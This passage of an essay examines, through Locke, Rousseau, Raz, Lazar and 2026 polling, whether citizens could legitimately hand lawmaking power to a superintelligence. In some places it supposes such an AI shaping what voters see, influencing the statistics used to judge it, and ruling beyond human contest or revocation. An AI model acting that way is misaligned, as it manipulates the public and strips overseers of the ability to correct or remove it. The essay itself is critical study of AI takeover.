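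In an intermediate case, the villagers might understand that the river will flood and still vote for their own halls. The machine would then serve their common good better than their vote did. G. D. H. Cole, who translated Rousseau into English, gives the best answer to this case in his introduction. The general will has to be general in two ways: it must aim at the good of all, and all or most of the citizens must actually hold it. One man may will what is good for everyone, but the state has a general will only when its people do. The machine's decision to build the wall would meet the first condition but not the second.

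Rousseau's chapter on voting supports this. He says that a vote reveals the general will only while the majority still aims at the common good. When it no longer does, he concludes, liberty is impossible whichever side a man takes. He does not suggest that someone wiser should then decide in the people's name. Governing well might still give the machine a claim to obedience, but it would not mean that the citizens who obeyed it were obeying themselves.

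### "Forced to be free"

A famous passage in Rousseau's chapter on the sovereign seems to support rule by a superintelligence after all. He says that the social contract tacitly includes a commitment that the whole body of citizens will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, which means that such a person "will be forced to be free". If a people refuses to follow its own general will, a superintelligence might claim to be freeing it by force.

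The phrase is less sinister in context. Rousseau has in mind a citizen who wants the benefits of the state without doing his share, such as a man who uses the roads but evades the tax that pays for them. When the others make him pay, they hold him to a law he helped make and that binds them too. In a footnote, Rousseau approves of the Genoese practice of putting the word "Liberty" on prisons and on the chains of galley slaves, because he thinks only criminals prevent the citizen from being free. Many readers will find that chilling, but it still concerns people who break the law they share with everyone else.

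The passage doesn't allow an outsider to compel the whole body. The right to use force comes from an undertaking the citizens gave one another, and the superintelligence is not a citizen. Rousseau's reason for the compulsion is also that it protects each citizen "against all personal dependence". When everyone must obey the law, no one has to obey his landlord or his neighbour. If a superintelligence could overrule all the citizens together, every one of them would depend on it.

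A supporter could answer that in the referendum the whole body compels, since four in five voters chose the superintelligence and it merely makes the rest comply. This would be right if the citizens still made the laws and the AI only enforced them. Rousseau would object no more to an AI tax inspector than to a human one. But under the referendum the citizens no longer make the laws. Those who voted yes have to obey next year's laws on the same terms as those who voted no, and neither group will have had any part in making them.

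Rousseau treats a mistaken citizen and a mistaken people differently. In the chapter on law, he says that individuals see the good but reject it, so others must compel them to follow their reason. The public, he says, wills the good but does not see it, and must be "taught to know what it wills". So a superintelligence that finds a people wrong about its own good may teach them but not compel them.

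Even this permission is dangerous, because Rousseau wants the people's guide to show it things as they are, "and sometimes as they ought to appear to it". A superintelligence that showed people things as they ought to appear could probably secure any vote without force. For the vote to remain the people's own act, the superintelligence would have to show things only as they are, and citizens would need sources of information it did not control.

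## Whether a ruler far wiser than its subjects changes the argument

Locke and Rousseau wrote about human rulers, and some of their reasons for distrusting power depend on human flaws. In section 13 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that self-love makes men partial when they judge their own cases, and he reminds defenders of absolute monarchy that monarchs "are but men". In section 92, he says history refutes the idea that absolute power improves a man's character, but that history covers only human rulers. If people built a superintelligence that had no self-love, this part of Locke's case would not apply to it, and his case would have to rest on his other arguments.

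### Natural equality

Locke begins his account of political power with equality. He says in section 4 that creatures of the same species and rank, who are born to the same advantages and use the same faculties, should be equal, with none subject to another. In section 6 he infers that nobody may treat other people as if they were made for his use, as "the inferior ranks of creatures" are made for ours.

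A superintelligence would not belong to our species and would have far greater faculties, so this premise does not make it our equal. The comparison with animals also raises a difficulty, because if better faculties entitle people to use sheep, a superintelligence might claim the same right over people.

In Locke's theology, greater wisdom does not by itself give a superintelligence the right to rule. God could set one creature above another, but only by a "manifest declaration of his will", and nobody has shown that he has made one in favour of an AI. Locke also holds that human beings are God's property, so a superintelligence would have no more right than a king to destroy them.

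Secular readers can find a better answer in section 54, where Locke says he does not think people are equal in every respect. Age, virtue and "excellency of parts and merit" may place some above others, but all have an equal right to their natural freedom, without being subject to anyone else's will. He adds in section 70 that a man may owe respect to a wise man, and more gratitude to a benefactor than he could ever repay, but that this gives neither of them a right to make laws for him. By this reasoning, people would owe enormous gratitude to a superintelligence that cured every disease, but they would not have to obey it.

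Locke was comparing people with other people, and the gap between a genius and a ploughman is tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. But if wisdom gives no right to command, it is hard to see why much more wisdom should give one, unless the less wise party can no longer govern itself. People would also remain each other's equals whatever kind of ruler they chose, so four in five voters would still have no arbitrary power over the remaining fifth that they could give to a machine.

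### Children and guardians

Locke accepts that some people need others to govern them. Children, he says, are born to equality but not in it. He compares their parents' authority to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off. Until a child can understand the law he lives under, someone else must guide him, and "he that understands for him, must will for him too". Rousseau denies that one adult can do this for another.

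A supporter of superintelligent rule could say that we are all children compared with a superintelligence and will never grow up. Locke provides for that case too in section 60, where he leaves people who never acquire the use of reason under the government of others for life.

Locke decides whether someone is an adult by asking if he is capable of knowing the law, not by comparing him with his guardian. English law presumed that a son had this capacity at twenty-one, and he then became free even if his father was much wiser. Locke jokes that his own son will be old enough to be free "just when his monarch is of age to govern". The joke is aimed at royalists, who had to admit that a king might inherit his throne as an infant and still obey his nurse.

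The analogy between subjects and children is stronger if the world has become more dangerous. A man who could run a farm in 1689 might be as helpless as a child among engineered viruses and millions of AI systems. Locke thinks good laws only fence us off from "bogs and precipices", and a superintelligence would see dangers that we could not.

Even so, failing to see a danger is different from lacking reason. Most adults cannot read an X-ray, but unlike toddlers, they know when to see a doctor, can choose one, and can decide what to do about the diagnosis. As long as adults can do these things, Locke's argument supports taking advice. If the world became so strange that they could not, it would give some support to a guardian.

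Parental power would also fall well short of what the referendum grants. In section 65 Locke denies that a parent can make permanent rules for a child's life, enforce them with death, or dispose of what the child earns. The power comes from the duty of care, so a father who abandons his child loses that power and a foster-father who takes over gains it. Parental power also prepares the child to do without it, so a superintelligence that ruled as a parent would have to teach people to govern themselves and then stop ruling them.

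The comparison with children also undermines the vote. Children do not elect their parents, and their contracts seldom bind them. A supporter cannot easily claim both that voters are like children and that their grant of all lawmaking power is binding.

People might still enter such an arrangement without explicitly agreeing to it. Locke supposes in section 74 that the first kings were often fathers whose grown children consented, perhaps tacitly, to their continued rule because it seemed to change nothing. A generation that an AI had taught, nursed and advised since birth might accept its government in the same way, and it would be hard to explain under Locke's theory why that was not consent.

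### Caligula's shepherds

Rousseau rejected the idea that rulers are a higher kind of being. In the second chapter of *The Social Contract*, he writes that if peoples exist for the sake of their rulers, then mankind is a set of herds, each with a master who guards it in order to devour it. He cites Philo, a first-century Jewish philosopher, who reported that the Roman emperor Caligula reasoned that since a shepherd is of a higher nature than his flock, the shepherds of men must be of a higher nature than their peoples. Rousseau remarks that Caligula could conclude from this either that kings were gods or that men were beasts.

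Rousseau's joke about Caligula, who claimed to be as superior to his subjects as a shepherd is to his flock, works because Caligula was a man. A superintelligence might really be that superior, and Rousseau seems to have seen that this would matter. In the chapter on civil religion, he says that the earliest peoples had gods for kings, and that they reasoned like Caligula and were right to do so. Only much later did people come to accept an equal as their master. So the shepherd passage ridicules human kings without ruling out a god as ruler.

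In practice, the men who spoke for those gods did the governing, and a company that spoke for a superintelligence might do the same.

Rousseau's main arguments do not depend on the joke. He lets his lawgiver, who has a superior intelligence and none of our passions, draft laws but not enact them. He also says that a will cannot pass to anyone else, and this argument applies to any ruler, however wise and whether or not it is human.

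Aristotle had taught that some people are slaves by nature. Rousseau answers in the same early chapter that Aristotle mistook an effect for a cause, because people born into slavery lose even the wish to escape. After two centuries of superintelligent rule, people might likewise be unfit to govern themselves. This could be a good reason to end the arrangement slowly, but it would not show that their ancestors had been right to begin it.

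### God-like princes

Locke comes closest to accepting an exceptionally wise ruler in his chapter on prerogative, the ruler's discretion to act outside the law for the public good. He gives this power to the executive because a legislature is not always in session, has too many members to act quickly, and cannot foresee everything.

These reasons would be stronger if the executive were a superintelligence and the legislature remained human, since six hundred people would be very slow by comparison. They would be weaker if the superintelligence made the laws itself, because it could amend a law faster than an official could decide to break it.

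Some English towns had decayed until hardly a sheepcote was left, yet they sent as many members to parliament as a populous county. The people had settled the form of the legislature, so it seemed that no lesser power could correct this. In section 158 Locke nevertheless lets the prince, who summons parliament, redistribute the seats in true proportion. He says that a measure of plain and lasting benefit to the people will always justify itself once it is done.

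A supporter of superintelligent rule could quote that sentence with some effect, but Locke's prince uses his discretion to give the people a fairer say. Locke calls the result the people's own act because they then choose their representatives on equal terms. That reason would not apply to a ruler who used the same discretion to end such choices.

Locke claims that English kings had the most prerogative when they were wisest and best, because people saw that these kings were working for the public good and did not object when the kings went beyond the law. He even says that such "god-like princes" had "some title to arbitrary power", because God governs the universe as an absolute monarch and these kings shared something of God's wisdom and goodness.

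This concession is surprising, because Locke denies that anyone can grant arbitrary power, but he takes most of it back in the same section. He insists that nobody in a society can ever have a right to harm the people, and he approves of a saying that nothing endangers a people's freedom more than a good king. When a good king breaks the law to help his subjects, they allow it. His successor then uses this precedent to claim the same power for his own ends, and the people have to recover their original right, sometimes after public disorder.

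### A ruler that never dies

A superintelligence would not have to pass its power to a less wise heir. If it could keep the same character forever, Locke's warning about successors would not apply to it directly. The most obvious objection is that its developers might retrain or replace it. But suppose they never did and nobody else could tamper with it.

A ruler that never changed would apply the founding generation's idea of the public good to people who lived centuries later. Locke observes in section 157 that the world is in "so constant a flux" that customs often outlast the reasons for them, as when decayed towns kept the seats in Parliament they had once deserved. If the English had installed an unchanging ruler in 1689 and given it the moral views of their parliament, it might still be protecting the slave trade.

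A better design would let the superintelligence learn and revise its views, but after a hundred years it might differ from the system the voters chose as much as a king differs from his great-grandfather. People would trust its new opinions because the old ones had served them well. The bad rulers Locke describes gained their power in the same way, through the trust that their good predecessors had earned.

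Revision for good reasons is better than inheritance, which gives no assurance of improvement. Citizens who revise their own views also depart from what their ancestors wanted. But citizens would need some way to tell whether the superintelligence was learning or drifting, and a people that had long since stopped questioning it would struggle to find out. The superintelligence's success might also persuade other countries to give the same powers to a worse system.

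### Authority as a service

Locke and Rousseau ask what a people can give to a ruler. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks instead how anyone could be justified in subjecting his will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that an authority is legitimate if it helps people do what they already have reason to do. More exactly, a person should follow its directives if doing so would help him act on those reasons better than he would by relying on his own judgement.

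When a government regulator bans a dangerous medicine, the decision should reflect the reason everyone already has to avoid poisoning himself, not the regulator's convenience. Once the regulator has decided, a man who knows no pharmacology does better to obey than to weigh the evidence again himself. Raz thinks a leading pharmacologist might not be bound in the same way, since she may know more than the regulator.

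This theory seriously challenges Locke and Rousseau because it does not require people to transfer authority to their ruler. Locke's objection that people lack arbitrary power over themselves, and Rousseau's that they cannot hand over their will, would therefore not apply. The theory also seems to fit a superintelligence better than it fits any human government. A superintelligence would know more than every expert, so even a leading pharmacologist would not be exempt from its authority.

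The writer Scott Alexander argued in October 2026 that the state is a service provider and that people may automate it. Much of what governments do fits this view. People want clean water, safe streets and quick verdicts, but few want to run the services that provide them. Replacing a policeman at a crossroads with traffic lights takes no liberty from drivers. If a machine could do a whole ministry's work better than its staff, keeping the staff for the sake of self-government might seem wasteful and irrational, especially to someone waiting for an operation. Locke should have some sympathy with this view, since he held that rulers may use power only for the good of the community.

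But a customer normally tells a service provider what to do and can dismiss it. A cleaning company does not decide how clean the office should be, set its own fee and forbid the client to hire anyone else. The comparison with a service is therefore a good argument for automating what Rousseau calls government, the work of carrying out the people's laws, but a weak one for permanently granting the power to make those laws. Voters disagree about what the state should provide and who should pay for it, and much of a legislature's work is settling that disagreement.

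The service conception does not support a permanent grant either. On Raz's account, authority extends only as far as it helps people and lasts only while it does, so the clause forbidding any later vote could not preserve authority that had stopped helping them. Raz also requires that getting the right answer on the question at hand matter more than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women choose for themselves, but that would give her no authority over whom they marry. Someone who accepts the service conception could still agree with Rousseau that lawmaking is like marriage in this respect. Someone who thought it was more like decisions about medicines, where getting the right answer matters more, would have little reason to hold a referendum at all.

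### Who has the right to rule

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) separates three questions about any power that some people hold over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and who has the right to use it. A superintelligence that governed wisely would have a good answer to the first question. If it followed public rules and accepted challenges to its decisions, it would have a good answer to the second. Lazar denies that these answers would give it the right to rule, which has to come from democratic authorization.

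He defines power as one-way control, and thinks that such control is suspect even when it does good, because it places the ruler above the ruled and takes away their control over their common life. He concludes that people have a good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. This reason is not always decisive. He allows that a good enough end could justify authoritarian means if nothing less objectionable would achieve something comparable, though he would say that something morally important had still been lost.

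The voters in the referendum could reply that they did authorize their ruler. But Lazar compares authorization to consent, which must be informed, public and revocable. The permanent version of the referendum fails this test because voters cannot withdraw their consent. The revocable version could meet it if citizens knew enough about how the superintelligence governed to decide whether to keep it.

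Many people would care more about results than explanations. A patient would rather have a treatment that works better, even if doctors don't understand why. Lazar answers that medicine has safeguards that government often lacks. Clinical trials can show whether a treatment works, and patients have reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. But no experiment can show what a particular defendant held in custody would have done if the judge had released him.

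A superintelligence that shared its subjects' interests would provide one of these safeguards, and a long record of success might earn it some trust. Lazar's other reply would still apply. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does very well. She is less self-determining than a person who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A superintelligence would be far more reliable than a horoscope, so its subjects would have better grounds for following it, but they would still be living by decisions whose reasons they did not know.

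Lazar explicitly assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorization, and Raz's followers can reject that assumption. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, challenges the service conception more directly, arguing that its test does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. For example, a government that narrowly loses an election may be more competent than its replacement, but almost nobody thinks that it may therefore stay in office. Raz's defenders could answer that ignoring elections would do more harm than a few years of worse government. That is usually true, but it makes the winner's right to govern depend on how much harm the loser would do by staying, and a superintelligence that stayed in power after losing might do no harm.

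### Rulers whose reasons people cannot follow

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have all assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Nobody stated the assumption because it had always been true. Rost thinks that once it fails, much of what people know about controlling power fails too.

To show this, Rost examines a milder arrangement than any version of the referendum. A superintelligence has authority only over a defined area, such as monitoring existential risks or treaty compliance. Human institutions can override or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate, which it does its best to carry out. Rost applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research, and finds that the arrangement fails four for reasons that better technology would not remove.

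Better institutions might fix two of these failures. Everyone would depend on a single superintelligence, and it would tend to acquire new areas of authority because legislatures would keep giving more work to whatever did it best. Rost thinks the other two require new political theory. Citizens could not assess the reasons for their ruler's actions. They would also live under a power that could interfere with them as it pleased, even if it never did, and that they could not effectively contest.

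The problem of reasons depends on the difference between secrecy and incomprehensibility. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its workings were a trade secret, but experts could have understood them if they had been disclosed, because the program was a simple statistical model. Even if a superintelligence disclosed all of its reasoning, people might be unable to follow it.

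People can sometimes check an answer they could never have found. Someone who is hopeless at crosswords can see that a solution fits. A superintelligence could likewise write short, clear laws and point to evidence for them that people could examine. But people can't check a claim that a new tax will raise wages in thirty years the way they check a crossword answer, and government involves many such claims.

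Rost grants that the service conception is the most promising defence of superintelligent rule, because subjects would have to judge only the ruler's record, not its reasoning. But even the record would be hard to judge. After the superintelligence had managed an economy for ten years, nobody could say with much confidence what would have happened without it. It could also predict which statistics people would use to judge it, and influence those statistics. Central banks raise a milder version of the problem, but a legislature with its own economists can see whether inflation is on target and replace the bank's governor.

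A superintelligence might meet Raz's standard perfectly, but citizens who could not tell whether it did would have little basis for relying on it. This reply to Raz is better than Lazar's because it accepts Raz's standard.

Locke asks less of citizens than Rost does. In section 168 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he expects a people to act when the majority feel the harm and are weary of it, and people can notice hunger or imprisonment without following a ruler's reasoning. The right to judge is therefore more usable under a far wiser ruler than Rost's argument might suggest. It is less useful against harms that people feel only when it is too late, or against a ruler skilful enough to keep them content while wronging them.

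Rost considers the objection that the result was built in from the start, because tests drawn from democratic theory are bound to fail a ruler whom nobody can understand. Rost answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely pass the test of accountability, while sentencing software does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to a ruler of another kind. Someone who judges governments only by their results could reasonably reject the tests.

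But that person would still need to know the results. She would want statistics that the superintelligence did not produce and, for comparison, places that it did not govern. If a country kept some towns under human administration so that people stayed in practice at governing, she could use those towns for comparison too, at least until their residents left for better hospitals elsewhere.

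## Who would have to consent

The referendum described at the start takes place in one country, whose voters already form a people. But a superintelligence that could run a country could probably also affect everyone outside it, through weapons, computer networks and trade. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the scientist Ruxandra Teslo finds it hard to see where the consent of most of humanity would come into a handover. For Locke and Rousseau, even that consent would not bind the rest of humanity unless everyone belonged to one people.

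### How individuals become a people

Locke argues in the *Second Treatise of Government* that nobody can come under another's political power without his own consent, so each person must agree to join a community. After that, the majority decides for everyone in it. Locke reasons that the community must act as a single body, and a body can move only where the greater force carries it. A member who obeyed only the decisions he liked would be as free as before he joined, so his agreement would not bind him to anything. Requiring everyone's consent to each decision would be hopeless, because some members will be absent through illness or business and others will disagree. The members can, however, agree to require more than a bare majority.

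Suppose thirty neighbours agree to dig a well together and to settle disagreements by vote. If twenty choose a spot by the road, the other ten have to accept it. A farmer who never joined does not have to help pay, even if all thirty think he should.

Rousseau makes the same point against Grotius, who held that a people can give itself to a king. Rousseau replies that it must already be a people before it can vote to do so, and asks what made it one. He also asks what right a hundred men who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He answers that majority voting itself rests on an agreement, which must have been unanimous at least once. He later calls this social compact the only law that needs unanimous consent. Those who oppose it do not prevent the others from making it, but they remain outside it, like foreigners among citizens.

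Locke and Rousseau can both require every member's consent because people who refuse do not become members. Requiring everyone's consent works for the well because a farmer who refuses can keep drinking from his own spring. It is much harder to apply to a ruler whose power reaches everyone.

### Whether humanity is a people

A supporter of a world referendum could quote section 128 of the *Second Treatise*, where Locke says that the law of nature makes all mankind "one community" and that people would need no other if none of them were corrupt. But this natural community has no common judge and has never agreed to majority rule. Locke says in section 14 that the rulers of independent states are still in the state of nature with one another.

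If four in five of the world's adults voted to have a superintelligence rule, they would therefore be in the same position as the thirty neighbours who want the farmer to pay. The giver's limit applies here too, because voters in other countries have no power over the farmer to hand to a ruler.

Rousseau considered whether humanity forms a single society in an early draft of *The Social Contract*. He was arguing against the French philosopher Denis Diderot, who had written of a general will of the human race. Rousseau replied that if humanity were a society, it would have a universal language and some way for each part to feel what happened to the others. Machine translation and the news now provide a little of both, but people can understand each other without having agreed to make decisions together.

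A passage in the published book fits a world ruler even better. Rousseau writes that a man who had enslaved half the world would still be only a private individual, and that his subjects would be an "aggregation" rather than an association. When he died, his empire would fall apart, like an oak burned to ashes. A superintelligence might hold its empire together longer, but its subjects would still have no common will. The will argument would then apply in an unusual way, because humanity would have no such will to hand over.

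Humanity could become a people if existing peoples agreed to merge. The thirteen American states did something similar when they adopted the Constitution. Nine ratifications were enough to bring it into force, but only among the states that had ratified it. North Carolina and Rhode Island were therefore free to stay out, and at first they did. Rhode Island joined in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the US Senate had put pressure on it by passing a bill to cut off trade with it.

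An amendment to the United Nations Charter could not replace each people's consent, because governments would ratify it, and the delegate's limit prevents a government from giving away its people's lawmaking power. States have accepted something close to majority rule under the Charter, since an amendment binds every member state once two-thirds of the members have ratified it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. But the conference that drafted the Charter in 1945 also recorded that a state could withdraw if it could not accept an amendment that changed its rights.

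These requirements may seem too demanding, since few existing countries began with an agreement among all their inhabitants. The Scottish philosopher David Hume objected in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that almost every government had begun in conquest or usurpation. If Locke's conditions are applied strictly, even the voters in the original referendum may not be a people.

A less strict view is that a people can form gradually, as its members get used to common courts and elections and find that they sometimes win. On that view humanity could become a people too, perhaps after a world parliament had spent some decades deciding smaller matters. A single world referendum would not provide that experience, and it would be odd for a new people to begin by giving up the right to govern itself.

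### One country acting alone

In section 95, Locke says any number of people may form a community because doing so "injures not the freedom of the rest", who are left as they were. That reason also limits what the members may do. If their well dried up the spring of a farmer who had not joined, he would no longer be left as he was.

A country that appointed a superintelligence to rule only within its borders might satisfy the condition. If the system then began giving orders abroad, no vote at home could authorize them. Locke would treat this as conquest. He argues in the *Second Treatise of Government* that conquest can destroy a government but cannot create a new one without the consent of the conquered people.

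Many cases would lie between these two. The superintelligence might put foreign companies out of business and win every trade negotiation while other parliaments still met and passed laws. Locke would probably not call this an injury to anyone's freedom, because a country may become richer or hire better diplomats without ruling its neighbours. Those neighbours would still have good reason to worry if they came to depend on that country for medicine or electricity.

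The limited version of the referendum would be especially hard to keep within one country, because weapons and epidemics cross borders. Its supporters can find some support in Locke's view that in the state of nature anyone may stop and punish those who threaten others. On this view, a superintelligence acting for one country could rightfully stop a foreign laboratory that was about to release an engineered virus, but it would have no right to make laws for every laboratory in the foreign country.

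A country with a superintelligence might also try to prevent every other country from building one, and call this self-defence. That claim would be plausible if a rival were building one for an attack, but less so if the rival only wanted what the first country already had.

### Dissenters with nowhere to go

Both philosophers infer consent from people who never gave it explicitly. Locke holds in section 119 that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws while he is there, whether he owns land, lodges for a week or merely travels on the highway. Rousseau holds that once a state exists, living in it counts as consent.

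For Locke, tacit consent creates a fairly weak tie. A foreigner who lives quietly in a country all his life must obey its laws, but he does not become a member of it. His duty to obey ends when he gives up the benefits he enjoys there. He may then join another commonwealth or help to found a new one in any part of the world that is "free and unpossessed".

If a superintelligence governed the whole world, there would be no other commonwealth to join and no unclaimed place to settle. On Locke's account, anyone who walked down a road would be consenting, so the only way to refuse would be to die. Rousseau says in a footnote that residence counts as consent only in a free state, because elsewhere family, property, necessity, violence or the lack of a refuge may keep a man in a country against his will, and under a world ruler no dissenter would have a refuge.

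Hume thought tacit consent was already a fiction in his time. He wrote that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is not free to leave his country. To say he consents by staying is like saying a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though someone carried him aboard asleep and he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

A supporter of superintelligent rule could fairly reply that this objection also applies to ordinary countries. Most people cannot easily emigrate, but few conclude that their country's laws do not bind them. In a democracy, though, a dissenter who cannot leave can still vote, campaign and hope to win next time. Under a permanent grant of power over the whole world, he could neither leave nor hope to vote the ruler out. A revocable grant would leave him a vote, which makes it much easier to defend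 on a global scale.

A world grant could set aside some territory for people who refused it. This would be better than giving them no choice, but many would have to leave their homes to live there, so they would not be left as they were. If the superintelligence had the final say over weapons in the territory, the inhabitants would still live under a ruler they had rejected. If it did not, they might build the weapons that the rest of the world had appointed it to prevent.

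### People not yet born

About ninety years after a referendum, almost nobody alive would have been old enough to vote in it. Locke says in section 116 of the *Second Treatise of Government* that a man's promises bind him, but that he "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". He adds that a child is born a subject of no country and may choose, once grown, which government to join.

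Locke allows a father to attach conditions to his land. If the land belongs to a commonwealth, a son who wants to inherit it has to accept that commonwealth's government, but he can decline the land and go elsewhere. If the founding generation attached a similar condition to the whole earth, as a supporter of superintelligent rule might suggest, their descendants would have no other land to choose.

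Rousseau reaches the same conclusion in his reply to Grotius. Even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them. Until they are old enough to decide, he may agree to terms for their safety and well-being, but he cannot hand them over irrevocably. Rousseau says an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be arbitrary. The permanent version of the referendum fails this test even if every adult votes for it.

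Edmund Burke and Thomas Paine disagreed about whether a real promise to obey a ruler could bind people not yet born. In 1689 the English Parliament submitted "themselves, their heirs and posterities, for ever" to William and Mary. Burke, a British politician who opposed the French Revolution, cited these words in 1790 against the claim that the English could choose their own rulers. Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that the members of that Parliament could bind themselves but had no right to bind later generations. He wrote that "man has no property in man" and that no generation owns those that follow.

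Two years later the French Declaration of Rights of 1793 adopted the principle. Its Article 28 says that a people always has the right to change its constitution, and that "one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws". The constitution it introduced never took effect. Voters approved it that summer, but in October the National Convention put off applying it until France was at peace.

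Every constitution binds people who were not born when it was adopted. No living American voted for the Constitution of 1787. Hume observed that if one generation died all at once and another replaced it, as with silkworms and butterflies, the new one could choose its own government. But because people are born and die every hour, he argued, newcomers have to conform to the existing laws.

Thomas Jefferson held a stronger version of Paine's principle. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he argued from mortality tables that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. Madison answered that this would bring a crisis each time the laws expired. He also thought that the living owed something to the dead for the improvements they had inherited, and he doubted that a society could ask each newcomer to consent to every law. He saw no solution except to treat people's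 failure to revoke old laws as tacit consent, as Rousseau had done.

Madison's answer is convincing for a constitution that people can amend, but it doesn't justify a referendum that gives a superintelligence power permanently. An American born in 1990 inherited the Constitution and a procedure for changing it, which is slow and difficult but has produced 27 amendments. A child born after the permanent grant would have no such procedure, so nobody could infer her consent from her failure to use one.

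Irreversibility alone does not make a decision illegitimate. People flood valleys with dams, hunt animals to extinction and let languages die, and their descendants have no say in any of it. But those descendants can still decide how to respond to what was done, whereas a permanent grant of authority to a superintelligence would take away their share in deciding about everything.

A supporter could also answer that refusing the superintelligence might be irreversible. If refusal led to extinction, there would be no later generations whose liberty needed protecting. Rousseau's remark about fathers supports part of this argument, since a parent may agree to terms that keep his children safe, but those terms lapse when the children grow up. The argument would therefore justify an emergency arrangement that each new generation could end, perhaps by a vote every nineteen years, as long as the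 superintelligence could not block the result.

### Whether people would say yes

Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, discusses a poll by the firm Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies regard as success. The results included these:

- 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
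- 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions.
- 67 per cent had a negative view of a future run by AI.
- 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.
- 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

Some of the questions made AI rule sound more attractive than others did. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), a written interview with the AI model Claude, mentions a question that compared life under AI to that of well-cared-for "pet dogs", with every comfort but little control. Two-thirds rejected it. In the same interview, Claude says six in ten rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. If Teslo's 59 per cent comes from that question, most respondents were refusing a ruler they had been told was good. The comparison with dogs probably put some people off, because it describes a loss of status as well as power.

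Chance would usually shift a result from a sample of this size by only about two percentage points, so a referendum on AI rule held in the United States in late 2026 would probably have failed. Even if everyone who did not reject AI rule had voted for it, support would have been about 41 per cent, roughly half of the four in five imagined at the start.

Rousseau would want a large majority in any case, because he holds that the graver a question is, the closer the vote should come to unanimity. He adds that a majority of one is enough when a decision cannot wait. Supporters of authorizing a superintelligence who fear a race to build one might appeal to this second rule, but he thinks it suits practical business, and that the rule about grave questions suits laws better.

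In an earlier survey of 8,559 people in January 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 69 per cent thought AI more intelligent than humans would be "mostly harmful" and 17 per cent thought it would be mostly beneficial (*AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, 2026). In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, accuses the firm of emphasizing the 69 per cent and burying a finding that 44 per cent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 per cent pessimistic. ITIF also calls the question about superintelligence a science-fiction hypothetical. That hypothetical is the relevant question for the referendum, though ITIF may be right to object to its use in a headline.

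Other pollsters have found a similar wish for human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 72 per cent of American adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on matters such as loans or parole without human supervision. People who would not let AI decide on loans unsupervised seem unlikely to consent to a superintelligence making all their laws.

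The results are less consistent on whether to stop AI altogether. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, whereas 58 per cent told Blue Rose they would push the button to stop it. Answers about unfamiliar futures probably depend a good deal on how the question is worded, and they could change if people saw AI govern something well.

No poll could authorize a superintelligence to rule, because answering a survey is not agreeing to obey. Polls are more useful as evidence against anyone who claims to know that the public would consent if asked. People in AI, whose own views are unusual, might be tempted to make that claim. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover.

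These polls covered only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Liking a product is different from wanting it to rule, but the gap suggests that a world referendum might pass while some countries voted heavily against it. Unless those countries had first agreed to join the others in one people, they would have no duty to obey the result.

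## Five proposals for AI rule put to the tests

Few Americans want an AI to rule them, but some of the people who build AI expect it to happen, and some hope it will. Scott Alexander defended the idea in October 2026 in his essay *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the essay distinguishes two views that critics tend to confuse. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if human interests suffer. Handoverism is the view that humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that putting aligned AIs (those that reliably pursue what people want them to) in control may serve those interests best. Parekh adds that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism, while Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

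Locke would reject successionism outright, because he holds that rulers may have power only for the people's benefit. Supporters of handover agree with him about that, but disagree about who decides whether a ruler is benefiting the people.

### The debate in late 2026

Teslo objected in November that handover would leave people comfortable but unable to decide where their civilization was going, and that it was hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world. A man who builds AI at one of the big companies told her that permanent rule by an AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other way for things to go. He still considered this much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die.

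Fear and resignation can make a handover sensible without making it binding. In his chapter on the right of the strongest, Rousseau imagines a man surprised by a robber with a pistol. The man would be foolish to keep his purse, but if he could keep it safely, he would have no duty to give it up. Rousseau concludes that yielding to force is an act of necessity, or at most of prudence, and not an act of will. People who voted for a superintelligence only because they thought it would rule them anyway would also be acting out of prudence. The comparison is weaker for voters who want the AI to save them from some other danger, since the AI would not be the one threatening them.

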